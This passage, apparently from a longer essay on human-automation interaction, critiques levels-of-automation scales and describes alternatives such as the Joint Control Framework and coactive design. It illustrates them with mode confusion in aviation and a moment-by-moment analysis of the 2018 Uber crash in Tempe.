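The airlines' experience is the better evidence, because they tried levels in daily work before changing their minds. Silence at a workshop is much weaker evidence, and critics of levels reported it. No one measured whether safety improved without levels in either case.

A scale of levels works better when each ability depends on the one below it. A car can't respond to every hazard unless it can steer and brake, so the SAE levels have a more natural order than a set of cockpit switches. Jamieson and Skraaning leave open whether levels will work better for driving than they did in aviation and drilling.

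Ladders also imply that the person has less control as the machine does more. Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. A phone camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when, and can change either setting with a tap. This combination is harder to achieve when the machine has to act faster than a person can respond.

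### A division that lasts seconds

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a report by the US Defense Science Board, describes a mission as a set of changing functions, many of which run at the same time. The division of work between the person and the computer may differ from one function to another and change from one moment to the next. A single level for the whole mission would have to average over these differences or describe only one moment.

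Suppose two drivers each make a one-hour trip in a car with a Level 2 system. One switches the system on after 30 minutes and leaves it on. The other's system switches between on and off every minute because the lane markings are poor. Both trips are 50% manual and 50% Level 2, but control changes once in the first and 59 times in the second.

Recording a new level at each change, as several scales for robots allow, would distinguish the two trips, but it would not show whether the drivers noticed the changes or what the driver and the car could each have done. In a 2018 paper that Kaber summarises, Naikar argues that levels describe "who does what", whereas designers who want a flexible system need to know "who can do what". A crew is more resilient if two people can restart a pump than if only one can, even if the same person restarts it every day.

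### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as if the system were in a different mode than it is. In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 after it strayed into Soviet airspace. Barshi attributes the deviation partly to the pilots probably not noticing that the autopilot had stayed in heading mode, which holds a compass direction, instead of changing to navigation mode, which follows the planned route. The autopilot steers in both modes, so a measure of how much work the machine does might not distinguish them, even though a 5° heading error puts an aircraft 87 km off course after 1,000 km.

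If a driver and a car's automation both act as if they have control, they may push the steering wheel against each other, which is annoying but noticeable. Nobody steers the car if each leaves control to the other.

Suppose a firm turn of the wheel in the motorway car switches off lane centring but leaves cruise control on. The driver swerves around a loose tyre, returns to the lane and relaxes. The car still holds its speed, so everything feels normal. If it starts 0.85 metres from the lane marking and drifts towards it at 0.3 metres a second, it crosses the marking after 2.8 seconds and 94 metres.

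A dashboard that showed "Level 1" would be correct but not very helpful, because Level 1 can mean automated speed or automated steering. Separate symbols for speed and steering would show the driver which one was no longer automated. Flemisch and colleagues reproduce Eom and Lee's comparison of level-based and function-based displays.

For *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017), Mica Endsley drove a Tesla Model S on real roads for six months and recorded her situation awareness and her difficulties with its automated features. The difficulties included mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, and distraction. Her awareness became more variable, and she made a series of separate decisions instead of controlling the car continuously. A study of one driver can't establish how common these problems are, but Endsley had studied automation for decades, so lack of expertise is unlikely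 to explain all of them.

The European research project HAVEit tried to ensure that either the driver or the automation was always in control during a change of mode. The automation gave up control only after a sign that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a button press. The researchers also tested designs that let drivers change mode with the accelerator, the brake or the steering wheel. Drivers understood all the designs, but some matched their expectations better than others.

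Some of HAVEit's signs that the driver is taking over are more convincing than others. In the motorway car, the driver's hands are on the wheel even while lane centring steers, so touching the wheel is no evidence of taking over. Force on the wheel is better evidence, although a driver who is stretching or reaching for a drink could also produce it.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

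Ability, authority, control and responsibility are separate, though a high level of automation can suggest that the machine has all four. Ability means having the skill, time and tools to do something, authority means being free to do it, and responsibility is a duty that others assign beforehand and judge afterwards.

Flemisch and colleagues want designers to keep ability, authority, control and responsibility consistent. An agent shouldn't have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than its authority and ability can support. A car that drives entirely by itself while its passenger takes all the blame would violate this principle. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, extends the analysis to autonomy and accountability.

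Consistent doesn't mean equal. When a junior pilot flies an aircraft, the junior has control, but the captain has the authority to take over at any time and may share the responsibility for a mistake. The authority to change who has control is therefore separate from control itself. HAVEit's cars also separated them:

| | Normal highly automated driving | Sudden emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Driver and car can both drive | Driver can't react in time |
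| Control | Mostly the car | The car |
| Authority to change the division | Driver decides, and the car may only suggest | Car may take over, and the driver may take control back |

In the emergency, the driver can override the automation despite being unable to respond well. HAVEit's designers accepted this inconsistency because the law at the time required that drivers be able to override it.

A machine's abilities can also exceed its authority. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes early Mars rovers that could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers controlled the rovers in detail because failure would have been so expensive. Calling these rovers highly automated would describe their abilities correctly but overstate their authority.

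Whether a person should have the final say depends on the context, according to *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012). Suppose a car calculates a 90% chance of a crash, where a crash is a loss of 100 units and unnecessary braking is a loss of 1. Braking automatically would certainly prevent the crash, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If the car asks the driver first and the driver responds in time in only 20% of cases, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, so the car should brake without asking. With plenty of warning, the driver might prevent 99.9% of crashes and never brake unnecessarily. The expected loss from asking would then be 0.9 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.09, slightly less than from braking automatically.

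Defenders of levels can reply that no scale was meant to measure all four things. The ten-level scale mostly describes authority over one decision, and the SAE levels assign duties, such as watching the road. This is a good reply as long as people read the scales that way. A sleeping person can't take over, even if it is their duty. EE World reports that Kaber's own criticisms of levels include their failure to identify who is responsible for outcomes.

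### Cutting a continuum into steps

Miller's *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* describes a level as a label for a range of fairly similar relationships between people and automation. Grouping them is convenient but assumes the differences within a level don't matter much.

Miller questioned that assumption in a 2018 reply to Kaber. As Kaber summarises it, Miller accepted that steps can show some causes of good or bad performance, but argued that they also leave out details designers need. Leaving out detail is useful once researchers know which details are unimportant. Miller thought they didn't know this yet, so they should develop better models of how people and automation interact before developing a scale of levels.

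Miller's example was an e-mail filter. Suppose the filter gives each message a spam score from 0 to 1. It deletes messages that score above 0.99, moves those between 0.7 and 0.99 to a junk folder, and leaves the rest in the inbox, so it acts with more authority on some messages than on others. If the user lowers the deletion limit to 0.9, the filter might delete 120 messages a week instead of 50. The user could then no longer rescue those 70 extra messages, even though the automation labels stay the same.

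The middle steps of a scale are also hard to tell apart. Kaliardos examines three categories that the FAA proposed for air taxis. A person "within the loop" always has direct control, one "on the loop" supervises actively, and one "over the loop" waits for the automation to signal that action is needed. Today's airline pilots do something like all three, since they fly by hand, supervise the autopilot and respond to alerts.

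Bradshaw and colleagues' seven myths include levels as one of several related mistakes:

1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy provide a scientific basis for planning new systems.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" are fully autonomous.
5. Full autonomy would remove the need for people and machines to work together.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace people or multiply what they can do.
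7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

A thermostat illustrates why the fourth is wrong. It controls a heater without help in an ordinary house but would fail outdoors in Antarctica. Its independence depends on where people install it as well as on its design.

Bradshaw and colleagues draw on the Defense Science Board's report to criticise levels. Its task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the military's real problems, and recommended that the Department of Defense abandon the debate over them. Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels treat reasoning, deciding and acting as interchangeable, and give software designers too little guidance.

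The task force mainly criticized the use of levels as a roadmap, with each level as the next milestone. That use is especially weak because improving a military vehicle's communication with its crew might matter more than raising its level. The argument is less damaging to the use of levels only to describe a finished product.

### The case for keeping levels

The same Defense Science Board report partly defends Sheridan, noting that people often misread his scale as meaning that a vehicle operates at one level or that a computer takes over a complete task. Several of the five assumptions therefore come from how people use the scale, not from the scale itself. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* also points out that a set of levels can take many forms, so the failure of one set doesn't rule out others.

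Levels are short and easy to remember, and they give people from different professions a shared vocabulary. Even Kaliardos accepts that they can help organise research and describe a technology's general direction. An engineer who hears that a system "asks for approval" knows at once that it needs some kind of button and a way to explain its proposal. A description of every function would be more accurate but much harder to discuss in the first meeting about a new product.

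Endsley's defence of levels is more limited. *Situation awareness and the future of automation* treats the level as one choice among several, alongside which functions to automate and when. Her broader model also includes the interface and the operator's attention. This answers the complaint that levels leave out too much, because the rest of the model covers some of what they omit.

Kaber similarly recommends using several methods in sequence. Designers would start with a scale of levels to identify feasible ways to divide the work. During detailed design, they would analyse how people and machines depend on each other and compete for resources. They would then test prototypes and, once the system is in use, observe the habits and shortcuts its operators develop.

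Jamieson and Skraaning come close to this view when they warn that levels may not last beyond the early, conceptual phase of design, though they and Kaber disagree about how much levels help in that phase. Kaber's recommended sequence is sensible, but it would need to be tested by comparing design teams that start with levels to teams that don't. If both groups produced equally good systems in the same time, levels would be a convenience at most.

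According to EE World, John Lee, another contributor to the 2018 debate, argued that considering several perspectives may work better than refining the single question of "who does what". For the motorway car, one team could ask who steers, and another how the driver learns that the car has stopped steering.

### Objections that also apply to layers

Layered models avoid the ladder problem because they don't rank amounts of automation. For example, a navigation app that plans a whole route can be placed on the strategic layer without deciding whether it is more automated than lane centring.

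Dekker and Woods's objection applies to layers, particularly if designers divide a task into layers before adding the machine and never revise the division. For example, drivers using lane centring have to check whether it is on, which isn't part of driving by hand. This job has no obvious place in the three task layers, but it fits in the cooperational layer of Flemisch and colleagues' framework.

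A layered grid also describes several automations better than a single level does, because each can have its own row. But lane centring and stability control both work on the operational layer, and the grid doesn't show what happens if they act together in a skid.

Both kinds of model have trouble describing changes that happen within seconds. The layers stay the same while the car overtakes the truck, but the entry for who steers changes four times: as the car leaves its lane, settles in the next one, leaves that lane and settles again. An accurate description would need five grids for a manoeuvre that takes less than a minute, and none of them would show how the driver learned about the changes.

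Miller's objection to steps also applies to layers if time alone separates them. With a limit of five seconds, a lane change that takes 4.9 seconds would be operational and one that takes 5.1 seconds would be tactical. Separating layers by purpose is less arbitrary, because deciding whether to pass a truck really is different from keeping the wheel steady. Some cases are still doubtful, such as speed control, whose layer is disputed.

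An entry such as "driver" in a layered grid can also mean that the driver is able to do the task (ability), is permitted to do it (authority), is doing it (control) or will answer for it (responsibility). Designers could fill in a separate grid for each meaning. The motorway car's entry for steering within the lane would then be "both" in the grids for ability, authority and control, but "driver" in the grid for responsibility.

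## Describing control moment by moment

An analyst can take a single episode and record what the person and each machine perceived, decided and did, and when, instead of giving the system one level. The analyst can do this even if the division of work changes quickly or the person deals with more than one machine.

### The Joint Control Framework

Lundberg and Johansson designed the Joint Control Framework for episodes in which control may pass between people and several automatic systems. It draws on the Extended Control Model, Rasmussen's way of describing a technical system from its purpose down to its parts, and research into situation awareness. They found that the three sources used similar levels under different names, and that the first two could not show how events develop over time.

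An analysis has three steps:

1. Map the processes. The analyst lists what needs controlling and which people and machines try to control it. Two aircraft approaching one runway are two processes until a controller combines them in one plan.
2. Work out on which of six levels the person and the machine can exchange information and commands.
3. Plot the exchanges on a time line.

The table applies the six levels to the seabed valve.

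| Level | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | The valve has jammed, rather than closed |
| 5. Effects | The overall goal | Stop the flow |
| 4. Values | Priorities and trade-offs | How much force to risk on an old handle |
| 3. Generic | Plans and functions that apply to many cases | The usual procedure for closing a valve |
| 2. Implementations | How to carry out the plan here and now | Gripping from the side, and starting when the current drops |
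| 1. Physical | Objects, measurements and movements | The handle's angle and resistance |

These levels describe what a decision is about, whereas levels of automation describe how much of the decision the machine makes. A computer that acts first and reports afterwards has the same level of automation whether it is choosing a grip (level 2) or deciding how much force to risk (level 4).

The timeline is called the Score because it looks like sheet music. It has six parallel lines, one for each level, and time runs from left to right. The analyst marks each point where someone or something perceives, decides or acts, and places each control on a line according to what it changes. For example, a lever that sets a vehicle's speed goes on the physical line, while a lever that sets how the computer balances speed against safety goes on the values line.

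### A control tower and a city full of drones

Lundberg and Johansson tried the notation on two episodes. In the first, from a control tower simulator, an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to land. The controller reads the aircraft's position and call sign on the radar display (physical) and concludes that it is ready to land (frames). The controller then checks the wind (physical), decides that it suits the planned landing (generic) and reads it out to the pilot (physical). Finally, the controller looks along the runway (physical), decides that it is clear (implementations) and that the aircraft can land (frames), and gives the clearance.

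All the controller's perceptions are on the lowest line, while the decisions are higher up. The equipment supplies raw details, and the controller has to work out what they mean.

The second episode is a procedure for a prototype system that manages drones over a city. The operator sees congestion or noise on a coloured map and sets a limit for it. The software then lets fewer drones take off, and the operator checks the map again. These exchanges are all on the values line, so the operator gets information at the same level as the decision. Later, the operator overrules the software's decisions about individual drones, which moves the work down to the physical line. If designers removed the map, the operator would have to estimate congestion from the drones' positions.

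The comparison suggests that people need help working upward from details to their meaning when a machine has little automation, and help checking downward when it has a lot, for instance to find out how the software calculated the congestion.

The same analysis can apply to a machine that monitors a person. Lundberg and Johansson suggest that software could detect a landing clearance, infer that the controller should already have checked the runway, and check its records to see whether that happened. Inferring a task from where the controller looks would be harder, because different tasks can involve looking at the same things.

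The two episodes show that the notation can describe very different kinds of work, but they don't test it. The drone system was only a design concept, and nobody compared the results with those of another method.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor records and video of the operator. The times and events below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The levels assigned to them are one possible reading.

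| Seconds before impact | Who | Point | Level | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Operator | – | – | Looks down to where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Software | Perception | Physical | Radar detects the pedestrian |
| 5.6 | Software | Decision | Frames | Classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Software | Decisions | Frames | Switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Software | Decisions | Generic | Predicts that the object will stay still or travel along the next lane |
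| 1.5 | Software | Decision | Implementations | Plans to steer around the object, which is now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Software | Decision | Frames | Recognises an emergency |
| 1.2 | Software | Decision | Values | Holds back braking for one second in case of a false alarm |
| About 1 | Operator | Perception | Physical | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Software | Action | Physical | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually |
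| 0.02 | Operator | Action | Physical | Turns the wheel, which switches off the system |
| 0.7 after | Operator | Action | Physical | Brakes |

The radar detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software never identified her as crossing the road. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and restarted its prediction of her path. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. On the Score, each change on the frames line erases the prediction on the generic line.

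Uber deliberately included the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After it, the software braked hard only if braking within its limits could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

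When the pause began, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. It travelled about 19 of those metres during the pause. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². Braking at that rate from the start of the pause would have stopped it in 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly. If they had taken 0.2 seconds to work, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 23 km/h instead of 63.

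The operator could have prevented the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It names the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

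### Details that "Level 4" leaves out

The NTSB says Uber's system was intended to be Level 4 automation. That is correct under J3016, which classifies systems by the intended product, but it doesn't describe the operator's job that night. Her instructions were to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

The time line also shows that the software gave her little help with that job. It tracked the pedestrian for 5.4 seconds before it gave her any warning. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement, but nothing on it required a response. Even an attentive operator would have had to judge from the road alone whether the car was about to respond. The car also began slowing for a planned right turn about 1.5 seconds before impact, which an operator could have mistaken for a response to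 the pedestrian.

A map of the processes also includes a machine missing from the time line, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

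After the crash, Uber removed the pause, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and let the software brake to make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, described in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber still intended to build a Level 4 system, so the old and new versions would have the same level, even though only the new one brakes in time to avoid hitting the pedestrian.

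However, a six-second timeline leaves out causes that develop over months. About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors could watch video of the operators, but rarely did. Both help explain why nobody stopped the operator from using her phone.

The record is also more complete for the software than for the person. The software's logs record its decisions, but the camera shows only where the operator looked, and the car's data show only when she moved the controls. Her own account doesn't reliably complete the record. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she hadn't touched it for about 19 minutes.

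### Coactive design

Designers also need to work out in advance which exchanges a person and a machine will need. Coactive design starts from their interdependence, or how each relies on the other during a task.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard and soft interdependence. With hard interdependence, one side can't go on without the other, as when a computer needs approval before it acts. Soft interdependence covers help that is useful but optional, such as a warning, a progress report or a remark that it has started to rain. They suggest that support for soft interdependence separates great teams from good ones. They base this on their own observations, and the claim would be hard to test without an agreed measure of a great team.

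Johnson and colleagues apply the method to a variation of level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the person has a veto, to show what it adds. The original table contains no function for stopping the computer. It also lists the steps in sequence, although a person who may have to stop an action must follow what the computer is doing while it works. They list what each side needs from the other at every step. To approve an action, for example, the person needs to know the computer's reasons and how confident it is, while the computer needs to be given any limits on what it may do.

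A fuller 2014 version of the method begins by dividing the job into small subtasks. For each one, designers record who could do it and who could help. They then ask what each side must be able to observe about the other and the task, what it must be able to predict, and how it can direct the other. The table shows this analysis for the seabed arm.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | Observe | Predict | Direct |
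|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the hand to the handle | Operator, slowly | Computer, by displaying a predicted position | Operator: the hand and how old the picture is | Operator: where the hand will be when a command arrives | Operator: move or stop the hand |
| Turn the handle | Computer | Operator, by setting a force limit | Computer: angle and resistance | Operator: when the turn should end | Operator: start, stop or change the limit |
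| Judge whether the valve is closed | Either, but not reliably | The other | Both: angle, resistance and a recent picture | Computer: when the operator will answer | Operator: order another check. Computer: request a judgement |
| Hold position against the current | Computer | Operator, by choosing a calmer spot | Operator: how hard the thrusters are working | Operator: when they will reach their limit | Operator: order the arm to let go |

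When designers assign levels, they can easily miss that the operator still needs information about a task left to the computer, such as holding position in the last row. If the current gets stronger while the hand is gripping the handle, the vehicle could drift and damage the arm. The operator can prevent this only if the display shows how close the thrusters are to their limit. Because messages are delayed, the computer also needs permission to let go by itself in an emergency.

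The table can include several possible arrangements at once. For example, the operator might judge the valve from the pictures when they are clear, and rely more on the resistance reading when the water is cloudy. The table therefore shows who can do each task, which Naikar found missing from levels of automation.

Researchers at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used coactive design, which several of their colleagues had helped develop, for their entry in the DARPA Robotics Challenge. In this US government competition, humanoid robots did jobs such as opening a door and turning a valve, while their operators worked remotely over poor communication links. The team's software could plan the robot's footsteps, and the operator could review and adjust the plan before the robot moved. The operator could therefore predict and direct the robot's walking without controlling its joints.

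The team came second in the 2015 final. This is good evidence that the method can work on a complicated robot under pressure, but not that it works better than other methods. The result also depended on the robot's hardware, the quality of the software and how much the operators had practised.

### Asking for help at the right level

The Reduced Autonomy Workspace uses the Joint Control Framework to design how a machine asks for help. It is meant for a highly automated system that works alongside a person and sometimes reaches the limit of what it can or may do alone. The machine has to decide whether, when and how to ask.

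Its designers give the example of two aircraft on crossing paths at the same altitude. The best solution is to turn one slightly to the right, but this would take it too close to airspace that another controller manages. A left turn is also safe, but makes the flight longer. The software has no authority to negotiate with the other controller, so it may ask the person it works with.

It would be better for the software to explain that the most efficient solution conflicts with the boundary rule, that no other traffic is in the way, and that the neighbouring controller would have to agree to an exception. This puts the question in terms of the goals and trade-offs the person is already working on, and the software then turns the answer into a new route. If the software said only that a right turn would bring the aircraft too close to the boundary, the person would have to study the traffic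 to find out why it proposed that turn and what the alternatives were.

When the software asks a question matters as much as how it words it. Suppose the aircraft has to start turning by 10:20, the controller needs a minute to answer, and the software may ask up to five minutes ahead. The software can then ask at any time from 10:15 to 10:19. If it detects that the controller is busy until 10:17, it waits. If the controller is busy throughout or doesn't answer, it chooses the left turn. A missed question wastes some fuel but doesn't make the flight less safe.

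The approach therefore needs a safe alternative and enough time, and Uber's software had neither when it detected the emergency in Tempe. The designers recommend the workspace only for situations that aren't critical, and alarms and backup procedures for those that are. The machine also has to detect that it needs help. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software had a wrong prediction and no indication that it needed help.

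There is little evidence on how well the workspace performs. Its designers ran the crossing aircraft as a scripted scenario in an air traffic simulator. The automation was fictional, and they assumed it could measure the controller's workload, perhaps by tracking eye movements. They didn't report a test with working controllers, so it is unclear whether well-timed questions would reduce workload or just spread the interruptions more evenly. A useful experiment would give controllers the same questions with and without adjusted timing and wording, and measure how long they took to answer and what they missed in the meantime.

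### What the detail costs

All of these methods take more work than assigning a level. The Tempe table needs 12 rows to cover less than seven seconds, even though it combines several changes of classification. At that density, an hour would need more than 6,000 rows. Most driving is less eventful, but an analyst would still have to go through the whole hour to find the parts worth describing. Lundberg and Johansson accept that long episodes, or ones with many simultaneous processes, may need software tools. They had not measured how much time their framework takes compared with others, or used it in a complete design project.

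The results also depend on the analyst's judgement. In the Tempe table, classifying the pedestrian as a bicycle is on the frames line, because it determines how the software interprets the situation. Another analyst could reasonably put it on the generic line, which includes types of things and their usual behaviour. The software's inference from radar signal to classification would then move up two levels instead of five, which would change the answer to where a person or a machine has to do the most interpreting.

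The times are much less open to dispute than the levels. Two analysts who disagree about every level would still agree that the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The timeline is probably the more valuable part of the method for crash investigations, and an analyst could use it without the six levels.

Lundberg and Johansson report no test of whether different analysts would produce the same Score. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Several analysts, working separately, could each produce a Score from the same video and sensor data, and researchers could calculate their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, as in the study of AI experts rating work tasks. They should measure agreement on the choice of points and on the levels separately, because analysts may agree on one and not the other. Coactive design needs a similar test, since two teams may divide a job into different subtasks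 or disagree about who could help.

None of these methods gives a lawmaker or a car buyer a simple category. A law has to state in advance which cars may let the driver look away, and a buyer can't compare two cars by reading hundreds of time lines. But regulators can set limits on particular parts of a time line, for example by requiring at least ten seconds between a request to take over and the moment the car needs the driver, whatever the car's level. Manufacturers could also include time lines of difficult situations in the safety cases that the new UN rules call for. Officials would still have to judge whether a manufacturer had picked the situations its system handles worst or the ones it handles best.
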